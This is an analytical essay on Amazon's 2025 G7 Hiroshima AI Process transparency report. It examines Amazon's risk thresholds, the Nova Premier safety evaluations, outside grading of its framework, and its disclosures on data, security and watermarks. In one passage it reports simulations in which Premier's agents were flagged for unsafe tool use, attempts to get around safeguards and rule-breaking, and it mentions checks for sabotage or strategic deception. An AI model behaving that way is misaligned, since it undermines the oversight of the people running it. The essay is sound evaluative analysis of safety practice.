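# Amazon's 2025 transparency report under the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

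## The G7 reporting framework and Amazon's place in it

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes in 23 pages how the company manages the risks of its artificial intelligence (AI) models. It consists of answers to a voluntary questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs for the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies. The questionnaire, which the OECD calls a reporting framework, asks organisations how they apply a code of conduct that the G7 issued in 2023. Most of Amazon's answers concern Amazon Nova, its own family of AI models, and the company adds examples from its other businesses where it considers them relevant.

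### From code of conduct to questionnaire

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, while Japan held the group's presidency. In a leaders' statement of 30 October that year, the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and a Code of Conduct, and called on organisations developing advanced AI systems to commit to applying the Code. The full text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is voluntary guidance for companies, universities, public bodies and anyone else who builds the most advanced models. Its 11 actions, in shortened form, are:

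1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's development and deployment.
2. After release, find and mitigate vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Report publicly on a system's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
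5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management, including privacy policies.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Prioritise research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise AI systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education.
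10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 describes dangers in the most detail. It lists the risks that testing should cover "as appropriate": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive hacking; harm to health, safety and critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias and breaches of privacy; threats to democratic values; and single events that set off a chain reaction across a city or a community. The Code attaches no numerical thresholds, deadlines or penalties to any of this. Organisations are to act in proportion to the risk, and they decide for themselves what is proportionate. *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (Inside Global Tech,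 2025), by lawyers at the firm Covington, notes that neither the Code nor the questionnaire is based on binding law, but both share themes with laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

The G7 promised in the Code to work on monitoring tools that would help organisations stay accountable. Italy took this up during its 2024 presidency, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire at the G7's request, with advice from businesses, academics and civil society groups. The *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), published by the UK government, describes the trial that followed. Twenty organisations from 10 countries, including developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI systems, tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The OECD then planned to trim the text where it duplicated other reporting schemes, build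 an online form, and create a brand so the public could recognise participants.

The finished version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 lettered questions in seven sections, each of which the OECD matched to specific actions in the Code.

| Section | Questions | Actions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
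| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
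| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

"Provenance" in the fifth section means the record of where a piece of media came from. Most of the questions are open-ended, and respondents choose how much to write. Several questions cover more than one topic. Question 1(e), for example, covers the metrics an organisation uses, the channels through which outsiders can report flaws, and any rewards for doing so. Question 2(g), on security, has five numbered parts, the last about programmes to detect insider threats, but a respondent can answer all five in a single paragraph. Only question 1(d), on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, is a yes-or-no question.

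The questionnaire contains no requests for test scores, incident counts or sums of money, so an organisation can complete it without giving a single measurement. This limits how far readers can compare companies, although comparison was one of the OECD's stated aims. Action 3 of the Code calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases" of advanced systems, but the questionnaire covers an organisation's practices as a whole, once a year. For information about a particular model, readers depend on whatever separate documents the developer has published and chosen to link.

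The submissions varied widely in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, lists page counts for 24 of the 2025 submissions. They range from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, with OpenAI at 30, Google at 28 and Anthropic at 10. Amazon's is 23 pages, a little above the middle. Page counts are at best a rough guide to how much each company wrote, since the published copies reprint every question.

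### What the OECD checked

Participation was open to organisations in OECD member countries, in members of the Global Partnership on AI (an international initiative on AI policy), and in countries that adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Under the OECD's rules for the first round, each organisation had to answer every question and attest that its information was accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD Secretariat then checked that the organisation came from an eligible jurisdiction, that it had answered all the questions, and that its links and other supporting materials were accessible. It did not assess whether the answers were true or adequate. The OECD then published each submission in full.

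An organisation that committed to the Code and completed the questionnaire also qualified for the "HAIP Brand", a public list with names, logos and reports. Under the rules, a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices or systems nor certifies that it complies with the Code. The OECD now says above its list of reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication, and that the organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy.

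Under the first-round rules, the OECD could ask for extra, non-public supporting information or for a supplementary submission between reporting periods. It could delist an organisation that failed to supply the supplement in time, gave information it did not itself believe to be accurate, or acted inconsistently with its own submission. Because the Secretariat did not routinely examine the substance of submissions, a case about inaccuracy or inconsistency would most likely have to start with an outsider, such as a journalist or a former employee. In practice, the form is a public self-description, and the main check on a company is that anyone can later hold it to what it wrote.

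Organisations could also be delisted for lateness, as the rules required them to complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. The OECD used softer wording elsewhere. In its launch announcement of 7 February 2025, the OECD (2025) described participants as "welcome to update their reports annually", and its background post on the launch, *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, refers to "annual reporting expectations".

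### When Amazon filed

In the February announcement, the OECD named Amazon among 13 leading developers that had "already pledged to complete the inaugural framework". It invited first reports by 15 April 2025 and said developers could submit later ones at any time.

Amazon's report was not in the first batch, which the OECD presented in April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names 19 organisations (the list has 20 entries, but Rakuten appears twice). Of the 13 companies in the February announcement, only Amazon is missing. The other 12 are Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. Amazon broke no rule, since the April date was an invitation, but its report came out more than six months after those of its main competitors.

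The OECD's current site dates Amazon's report 31 October 2025, but an earlier downloadable copy, the one with 23 numbered pages, is dated 4 November. Time zones cannot explain a gap of nearly four days. The dates also differ for the Danish company Milestone's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which is dated 15 October on the current site and 16 October in the older copy. Perhaps one date records the submission and the other the posting, but that is a guess. By the dates in the OECD's list, Amazon's report was the 22nd of 25 from 2025, after Milestone's and before those of Hitachi (13 November), ABEJA (18 November) and Infosys (29 December). Using the dates in the older copies would not change this order.

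The OECD published its analysis of the first reports on 25 September 2025, five weeks before Amazon's report came out. The paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), drew on submissions by 20 organisations, and the OECD's summary post, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, gives the same number. This matches the dated list, where 20 reports precede the paper: the 19 from April and one from TELUS Digital in May.

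The 2025 paper's findings do not describe Amazon's answers, because Amazon's report was one of five from the initial round that had not been published when the paper appeared. Later OECD pages, including *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, therefore cannot be right that the paper analysed all 25 reports from that round. The OECD has set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for submissions to its next review.

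Under the 12-month rule, a new Amazon report would have been due by the end of October 2026, or in the first days of November counting from the later date. On 30 November 2026, the OECD's list had no new Amazon report, although it had 2026 reports from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is less clearly a lapse than it would have been a year earlier, because the OECD (2026) only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually when it launched Version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026.

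### What the report covers

In its first answer, Amazon describes itself as both a developer and a deployer of AI and says "this report focuses on the Amazon Nova models". The family includes Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier, which respond to users' prompts, as well as Canvas for images, Reel for video and Sonic for speech. Customers use them through Amazon Bedrock, which is run by the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and also offers other models.

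The examples from elsewhere in the company appear mainly in the last two sections of the questionnaire and include cooling systems for data centres, software that reduces the energy and water use of buildings, and mapping of damage after natural disasters. Readers learn a fair amount about how Amazon develops and tests Nova, but much less about the risks of the other AI it builds, uses or hosts. This is a considerable restriction for a company as broad as Amazon, though the company states it openly at the start.

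Amazon classifies Nova's risks through its own Frontier Model Safety Framework, a policy on severe dangers from its most capable models. The policy sets Critical Capability Thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which Amazon undertakes not to release a model without suitable safeguards. To find out what a model can do, Amazon lists three main methods:

- **Automated benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which software scores the model. Amazon uses public sets, private ones, and others that imitate what it expects customers to do.
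- **Red teaming** means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully. Amazon's staff, automated tools and outside parties all do this, across safety, security, privacy, fairness and truthfulness, and the company brings in specialised firms and academics for CBRN risks.
- **Uplift studies** measure how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task compared with the other resources they could use.

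## What Amazon reported on severe risks and model testing

Amazon describes how it looks for dangerous abilities in its models, and what it does about them, in section 1 of the questionnaire and three answers in section 2. The answers are short, and most of the substance is in two linked documents, the Frontier Model Safety Framework and a July 2025 evaluation of Nova Premier.

Amazon's answer to question 1(a), on how an organisation defines and classifies risks, is typical. It refers to the framework's Critical Capability Thresholds but does not state the thresholds or name the risk categories, so readers have to look them up in the framework.

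### The three thresholds

The framework is a five-page policy with an appendix on security practices. In it, Amazon sets one threshold for each of three risks:

- **CBRN weapons:** the model can give expert-level, interactive instruction that provides "material uplift" beyond other public research and tools, and that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** the model provides enough material uplift for a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
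- **Automated AI research and development:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the making and deployment of advanced models that pose severe risks, for example by speeding up work on CBRN weapons.

The framework has no figure for how much uplift, or improvement in people's performance, is "material".

These thresholds are high. A model has to meet every condition in the CBRN threshold, including reliability, so one that gave novices a lot of help, but with mixed results, could stay below it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared Amazon's wording with the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found an explicit reliability condition for CBRN only in Amazon's. The third threshold requires full automation, so a model that did nine-tenths of a laboratory's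 AI research would not reach it.

Amazon commits to running two kinds of evaluation before it deploys an advanced model. A "maximal capability evaluation" tests the limits of what the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" tests whether its protections are adequate. If a model reaches a threshold, the testing team must report this to the senior vice-president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon must then add safety measures, such as extra training and filters on prompts and outputs, meant to stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability. It must also add security measures meant to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or disabling its guardrails.

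Amazon's senior leaders approve the plan and review the results of the safeguards evaluation before they decide whether to launch. The company's promise to hold back a model without suitable safeguards applies only to deployment, so it could keep developing a model that had crossed a threshold. Amazon's own executives make all of these decisions, although the company promises to publish information about its safety evaluation in connection with each launch.

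### The Nova Premier evaluation

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the model in all three areas and concludes that it was safe for public release. All seven authors worked for Amazon. They compared Premier with an earlier model, Nova Pro. The table below shows the main benchmark scores. The last column and the figures for the virology and hacking tests come from *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026).

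| Test | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the right fix for a faulty laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols, in free text | 10% | 23% | 24% |
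| Virology Capabilities Test | Solve practical problems in virology | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | Solve hacking exercises alone | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, guided | Solve hacking exercises with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

On CBRN tests, Premier scored only slightly higher than Nova Pro for knowledge but much higher for laboratory procedure. On the virology test, it also outscored expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% even with internet access. These tests measure knowledge and troubleshooting, but not directly whether the model could help a person build a weapon, and the paper does not specify what score would have reached the threshold.

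Nemesys Insights, a firm that Amazon uses for CBRN assessments, looked more closely at biology. It chose 120 prompts, and three experts scored each of Premier's responses. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as prompts it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues put the failure rate at 61%, which would imply that the experts had marked about 72 prompts this way. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

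Nemesys concluded from what the paper calls a "limited exploratory analysis" that Premier routinely showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological threats. This finding is much less reassuring than "safe for public release", because although the model was under the threshold, it directly answered most of the questions that experts wanted it to refuse.

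Experts graded the model's answers, but nobody tried to carry out a task with its help, so this was not an uplift study either. Krishna and colleagues list uplift studies among their methods but do not describe one of Premier. They also describe no expert testing of chemical, radiological or nuclear risks.

To assess offensive cyber operations, Amazon used public question sets and Cybench, a set of 40 exercises that require finding a hidden string by exploiting a flaw or breaking a code. Premier did better than Nova Pro on the questions but solved no more of the exercises, completing one alone and three with guidance. Amazon's own security teams then tried to get the model to write malware that would escape detection and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. They concluded that the model met the framework's requirements, and the paper credits its refusals and content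 filters. The paper gives no figures for this part, including how many attempts the teams made or how many succeeded.

The tests of AI research used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering tasks in which a model works alone with limited computing power. In one task, Premier had to repair a damaged language model and worked out much of its structure, but the submission crashed. In another, Premier built a working model under strict programming rules, but that model performed no better than the one it started from.

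Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which copies of Premier worked together or competed on research goals. Other AI models checked their conduct for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the rules of the simulation. They flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's, and found at least one problem in 56% of Premier's scenarios, compared with 33% of Nova Pro's. Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's more complex interactions and report that no behaviour crossed a critical threshold. That result was almost guaranteed, because the research threshold concerns full automation and an agent can break many rules without coming near it. The near doubling in flagged behaviour therefore triggers no action under the framework.

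The evaluation also fits poorly with Amazon's statement, in answer 1(a), that it uses "maximal capability assessments". To find the limit of a model's abilities, testers need to remove its filters and get past its refusals, as a determined attacker might. In at least one Cybench exercise, a content filter stopped Premier before it could finish, and the model Nemesys tested refused about a sixth of the prompts. The results therefore partly measure Amazon's safeguards and may understate what the underlying model could do.

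### What "independent verification" involved

In answer 2(h), Amazon says the Premier evaluation included "independent verification from specialized firms like Nemesys Insights" and METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. METR had also given Amazon feedback while the company was writing the framework.

Nemesys chose its own prompts and drew its own conclusion, so its work counts as independent evidence, although the test was small and covered only biology. METR instead reviewed material that Amazon had sent. It read the full transcripts of six RE-Bench tasks and the logs of the simulations, and rescored the RE-Bench submissions by hand. Each submission either did not work or fell well short of the reference solution. METR found no precursors of sabotage or strategic deception in the scenarios, but noted that filters had been active and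 recommended repeating some tests without them. It concluded that Premier had not crossed the research threshold and that better prompting or modest further training would probably not change this.

METR's review is a useful check on how Amazon interpreted its results. It could not show what Premier would have done in tests that Amazon did not run, and the paper describes no experiments by METR itself. Amazon's internal teams carried out the cyber evaluation, and no outside organisation checked it. Krishna and colleagues nonetheless write in their introduction that external reviewers agree the model is safe for public release. As the paper describes them, the findings of Nemesys and METR were narrower, each about a particular threshold. Amazon's report is more careful, claiming outside verification only for CBRN and AI research. Still, few readers would guess from the report's wording that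 one check was an exploratory test of 120 prompts and the other mainly a review of transcripts.

### What the answers add and leave out

Amazon's answers mostly name programmes and partners. The company says it invests in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws, and in programmes for coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities. Its partners include the Frontier Model Forum (through which developers of advanced models share findings), the Partnership on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and research centres at the University of Southern California and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

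Amazon takes part in committees on AI and on cybersecurity and privacy at the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It also works with the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, the engineers' association IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force, and C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for recording where media files come from.

Some of this text is reused. The five kinds of partnership in answer 1(f) closely follow a list in the framework. Answer 1(c) contains the words "In this service card", apparently left over from one of Amazon's AI Service Cards, which are public documents on a model's intended uses, limits and safety design.

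The clearest gap is in Amazon's answer to question 1(e), on whether an organisation uses metrics to evaluate risks and, if so, "with what caveats". Amazon answers yes and refers readers to answers 1(a) to 1(c), which contain no scores or caveats. It could have cited caveats from the Premier evaluation, such as the limits of the Nemesys test and METR's point about filters. In the rest of the answer, Amazon mostly describes the security of its cloud, including systems that detect "millions of threats each day", and does not explain how an outsider would report dangerous behaviour by a model.

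Other answers also lack detail. Question 1(h) is about measures against systemic risks, and Amazon lists the kinds of organisation it works with but doesn't name a systemic risk. Question 2(a) is about the steps it takes to address risks, and Amazon gives a short summary and refers to the framework. In 2(b), on how testing leads to action, Amazon says tests provide "actionable insights" for choosing safeguards, but gives no example of a test that led to a change.

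### How outsiders assessed the framework

Two outside groups have compared Amazon's framework with those of 11 other companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all 12 for the organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon's overall score was the median.

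| Area | Amazon | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 11% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 16% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 21% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Amazon did best on security. It scored 90% for defining measures to prevent model theft, the highest mark of any company on that criterion, and 75% for its launch decision procedure. It scored zero on internal audit, board oversight and whistleblower protection. The reviewers also criticised it for not explaining why it left out risks such as persuasion and loss of control, for not stating how much risk it would accept, and for setting only one threshold in each area, while some competitors set several.

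The grades are for companies' documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less in practice than it writes down. They also acknowledge that their benchmark is deliberately ambitious. Eight of the 12 companies scored 20% or lower. SaferAI had helped one of the companies it graded, the Emirati firm G42, write its framework, which came third.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements and records which of 12 policies have them, without giving scores. Amazon's policy has eight. It lacks conditions for halting the development of a model, as opposed to its deployment. METR found such conditions in eight of the 12 policies.

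The two assessments judge Amazon's testing schedule differently. METR counts Amazon's policy among those that specify the timing or frequency of evaluations, while Stelling and colleagues gave it zero for frequency. They looked for tests repeated at set time intervals and as computing power grows, whereas Amazon commits to testing during training, before deployment and before major updates. Amazon has apparently not replied publicly to either assessment.

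### Later evaluations and the unchanged framework

The evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, published in January 2026, included the kind of human study that was missing for Premier. Nemesys ran an exercise with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold, but found meaningful uplift in the radiological domain, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring of related topics. The study would have answered question 2(b) well, but it was published three months too late to be included.

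Krishna and colleagues do not explain the reference to an "overall" threshold, which is puzzling because the framework does not average across kinds of weapon. The framework refers to "a CBRN weapon", which suggests that one kind would be enough. But uplift is only one of the conditions, and the model may not have met others.

Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 hacking exercises alone and six with guidance. The guided result is double Premier's score, a rise of 7.5 percentage points that the paper incorrectly describes as a 7.5% uplift. Testers also tried the model in more realistic simulated networks, with and without human help, and concluded that it did not cross the cyber threshold. METR again judged that the model was below the research threshold. In its own statement, which the paper includes this time, METR said it relied "primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared with us",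 along with information meant to rule out serious underestimates of the model's abilities.

The July 2026 paper by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys set a numerical threshold for "material uplift". In the study, 527 participants who were not experts in the relevant field wrote attack plans with or without help from an unnamed model that had not yet been released. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model's help. Uplift counted as material if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure, both for plans written from scratch and for existing plans that participants revised.

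The model met this criterion only in the radiological domain, where it also exceeded the study's other criteria. Amazon then added training data and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits. The finding resembles the one for Nova 2.0 Lite, but the participant numbers differ and the paper does not name the model, so the two findings may come from different studies. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate how well they would have worked.

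In the framework, Amazon promised to review the document at least once a year and update it as necessary. It appears not to have published a revised version by early December 2026, and Gupta and colleagues were still citing the 2025 text in July. Amazon may have reviewed the document internally without changing it. In September, the company publicly called for careful testing of AI, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

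Amazon's models have changed more than its policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that the company was winding down most of the Nova family, including Premier, by the end of July. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, an advanced model with open weights, which customers can run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. Several of the framework's protections work only while Amazon controls access to a model. Amazon cannot filter prompts or watch for misuse on other people's machines, and guarding weights against theft serves little purpose once anyone can download them. With a model like Ergo, safety depends much more on how well Amazon measures the model's abilities before release.

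## What Amazon reported on data, security, incidents, watermarks and research

The rest of Amazon's answers vary in detail, from a step-by-step account of how its text models handle a prompt to little more than a "yes". Many rely on linked documents, mainly the AI Service Cards and an appendix to the Frontier Model Safety Framework. Some of these links lead to a real answer, but others lead to the same general wording used in the report.

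### How a Nova model handles a prompt

Amazon gives its most concrete answer to question 2(d), which is about data quality and harmful bias. It lists six steps for Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier:

1. The model receives a prompt from a customer's software or through a web console.
2. Filters check the prompt against goals such as safety and fairness.
3. The model may add material to the prompt to support a feature the user has requested, such as passages from a knowledge base.
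4. The model generates a response.
5. Filters check the response for safety and other concerns.
6. The model returns the final response.

Amazon says it shapes how a model of a given design behaves mainly through the training data and the filters. During development, it trains the model on "curated data", then adjusts the weights through supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning with human feedback, which rewards the kinds of response that people prefer. Amazon also tunes the filters, for example to block profanity or protect private information.

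This explains the product well but leaves out most of what the question was about, including how Amazon judges the quality of its data and how it measures bias. Amazon has published some figures on bias elsewhere. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), the service card for its image model, reports that Canvas blocked 97.3% of the bias observed in a red-teaming dataset, and that it drew women 52% of the time when prompts called for a human face without specifying gender. Outsiders cannot check these results because the test sets are private. *Amazon Transparency Report*, an assessment against 100 indicators by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that Amazon had published no figures on fairness, robustness or privacy for Premier.

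The filters are also less fixed than the six steps make them seem. On 21 October 2025, shortly before the report came out, Amazon began letting approved business customers adjust them for Nova Lite and Pro in one US region. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), these customers can adjust the filters for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but protections for children and privacy stay in place. Some businesses have legitimate reasons to process sensitive material, but Amazon does not mention the option in its report.

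The six steps soon reappeared, almost word for word, in AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), the service card for the model that Amazon's researchers call Nova 2.0 Lite. The filters' stated goals there are safety and security, and no longer include fairness.

### Customer data and copyright

Amazon says in answer 2(f) that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts or the models' responses. Amazon also says it does not share them with other customers or Bedrock partners, or use them to train its models.

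These promises cover Bedrock only. Amazon also offers Nova to the public at nova.amazon.com. Stanford CRFM recorded that Amazon keeps users' interactions on that site and may use them to improve its services, including AI models. Amazon's answer is accurate about Bedrock, but a reader could easily assume it applies wherever Nova is offered.

The promise not to review prompts also affects how Amazon can look for misuse. In the Canvas card, AWS says that Bedrock's abuse detection is fully automated and that no human has access to what customers enter or receive. If the system detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, it blocks the request, and Amazon may report the case to the authorities. The lack of human access protects confidential business data but probably makes unfamiliar kinds of misuse harder to notice.

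Question 2(e) is about how an organisation protects intellectual property, including copyrighted content. Amazon mainly describes how it protects its customers. If someone claims that the output of a generally available Nova model infringes their rights, Amazon will indemnify the customer without a cap. A separate, standard indemnity covers claims about the models and their training data. AWS still advertises uncapped indemnity for its Nova 2 models.

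An indemnity gives Amazon a financial reason to avoid infringement, but it does not give authors or artists control over their work. Amazon does not explain in its answer how rights holders can keep their work out of its training data, and Stanford CRFM found that it does not disclose its web crawler's name or how websites can opt out.

### Security

Amazon's answer to question 2(g) is thin, even though the underlying information exists. It replies to all five parts in two sentences. The first is a general statement, copied word for word from the opening of Appendix A of its safety framework, that its AI security builds on the controls it uses across the company and its cloud. The second refers readers to that appendix and to another part of the framework. Amazon also left the box for further comments at the end of the section empty.

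The appendix fills three dense pages and covers Amazon's security in general. Readers have to match it to the five parts themselves:

| Part of question 2(g) | What Amazon discloses in Appendix A | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| i. Assessing cybersecurity risks and setting policies | Central teams carry out threat modelling, attack simulations and compliance checks. Every software and AI project must pass a security and safety review. | Yes |
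| ii. Protecting model weights and trade secrets | Amazon encrypts model data and isolates the computers used for training. Only staff in approved groups can reach the data, using hardware security tokens. | Yes |
| iii. Managing vulnerabilities | Amazon scans code, runs bug bounties and contributes fixes to open-source software. It gives no deadlines for repairs. | Partly |
| iv. How often it reviews security measures | Amazon describes "regular" reviews of data centres and audits of access groups, without an interval. | No |
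| v. Whether it has a programme to detect insider threats | Amazon checks employees' backgrounds where the law allows and monitors their access to sensitive material. A security team investigates unusual patterns. | Yes |

Much of this is specific. For instance, every code change must involve two people, and Amazon keeps records of physical access to its data centres for at least 10 years. Stanford CRFM gave the company credit for the appendix under its indicator for preventing the theft of model weights. Amazon could have answered part v with a "yes" and a sentence of explanation. Part iv may have no single answer, because many of Amazon's checks happen when a project or a piece of code changes, but the company could have explained that.

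In the appendix, Amazon calls these controls a baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that it was still developing for models at its Critical Capability Thresholds. It does not describe those approaches, which would matter most for the models the framework is meant to address.

### Training data

Question 3(d) asks about the sources of training data, including the work of people who label or improve it. Amazon answers "yes" and refers to its service cards and technical documents. The cards for Canvas, Reel and Nova 2.0 Lite repeat the broad categories from Amazon's answer to 2(d), with no further detail on where the data came from: licensed and proprietary data, open-source datasets and "publicly available data where appropriate".

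Amazon's "Yes" to 3(d) is generous given how little it disclosed about its data sources and annotators. Stanford CRFM gave Amazon zero on all ten indicators about particular data sources and the people who create or label data. Amazon had announced a licence to use content from *The New York Times* but did not disclose whether it had other licensed sources. It also did not disclose what annotators earn, where they live or what instructions they receive.

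Amazon has since published more in AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, which covers its AI services in general. The company acknowledges there that its data may include pages collected from the web, synthetic data, material protected by rights and some personal information. It names no sources and gives the size of its datasets as anywhere from thousands to trillions of data points.

European law calls for more detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, all providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, assessed Amazon's summary for Nova 2.0 Lite in August 2026. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gives the summary a C+ for both transparency and usefulness. The summary mostly follows the template but has no itemised list of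 large public datasets, and AIAL gave its data processing section 17% for completeness.

### Governance, incidents and standards

Amazon says in answer 4(a) that a central Responsible AI Governance team coordinates policy across the company. Other teams set requirements for the staff who build AI products, and assess their progress. Amazon updates its policies in response to new technology, risks and best practices, but gives no schedule. It offers staff training on responsible AI, governance and security, but doesn't specify who must take it or how many people have. In answer 4(c), it says it gives business customers more detailed information about its risk management than it publishes.

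Amazon's answers on incidents are vaguer. It says it documents the steps it takes and has procedures for sorting, escalating and resolving reports, but it does not describe the records it keeps. Question 4(f) covers whether an organisation shares information about AI incidents with others and whether it reports any publicly. Amazon describes "a structured approach" that balances transparency with security, and refers to a passage in its framework about sharing findings with other developers and government bodies. That passage does not mention incidents or public reports, so Amazon leaves the question about public reporting unanswered.

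Amazon could have given the OECD a better answer by saying that it reports security flaws publicly but has no equivalent policy for misuse. Stanford CRFM found that Amazon publishes bulletins about security vulnerabilities and runs a bug bounty that covers its generative AI applications. Participants must agree not to share their findings with any third party. CRFM also found that Amazon has a form for reporting suspected abuse but has not disclosed a procedure for making incidents of misuse public.

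In answer 4(h), Amazon says it uses international standards or best practices for AI risk management "as helpful", but it names none. Elsewhere in the report it lists the standards committees it belongs to, but a company can help write a standard without following it. The Canvas card mentions support for customers who must comply with the GDPR, a European law on personal data, and HIPAA, an American law on health data, but neither is a standard for managing AI risk.

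### Watermarks and Content Credentials

Question 5(a) is about how people can know they are dealing with an AI system. Amazon replies that Nova models have tools for watermarking, recording provenance and detecting AI-generated content. These tools help someone examine a picture or recording, but they don't tell a person in a conversation that they are talking to a machine. Premier produces only text, which has no watermark, and a caller would not notice the nearly imperceptible watermark in Nova Sonic's speech.

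In practice, Amazon leaves disclosure to the businesses that build products with Nova. In the cards for Canvas and Reel, it advises customers that they "should consider disclosing" their use of machine learning to the people affected, where appropriate. Amazon does not mention this recommendation in answer 5(a).

Amazon is much more specific in answer 5(b), on marking AI-generated content. It uses two techniques, invisible watermarks and Content Credentials. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern within the image, video or sound itself. Amazon's detection tool can find it and show that a file came from a Nova model, but people can't check without the right tool. Content Credentials are signed data attached to the file under the C2PA standard. For images from Titan, an older Amazon model, they record the model, the platform and the type of task, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials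 for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). Anyone can read them with free public tools, but they are easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot, so the two techniques work best together.

| Model | Output | Invisible watermark | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | Images | Yes | Yes |
| Nova Reel | Video | Yes | Version 1.1 |
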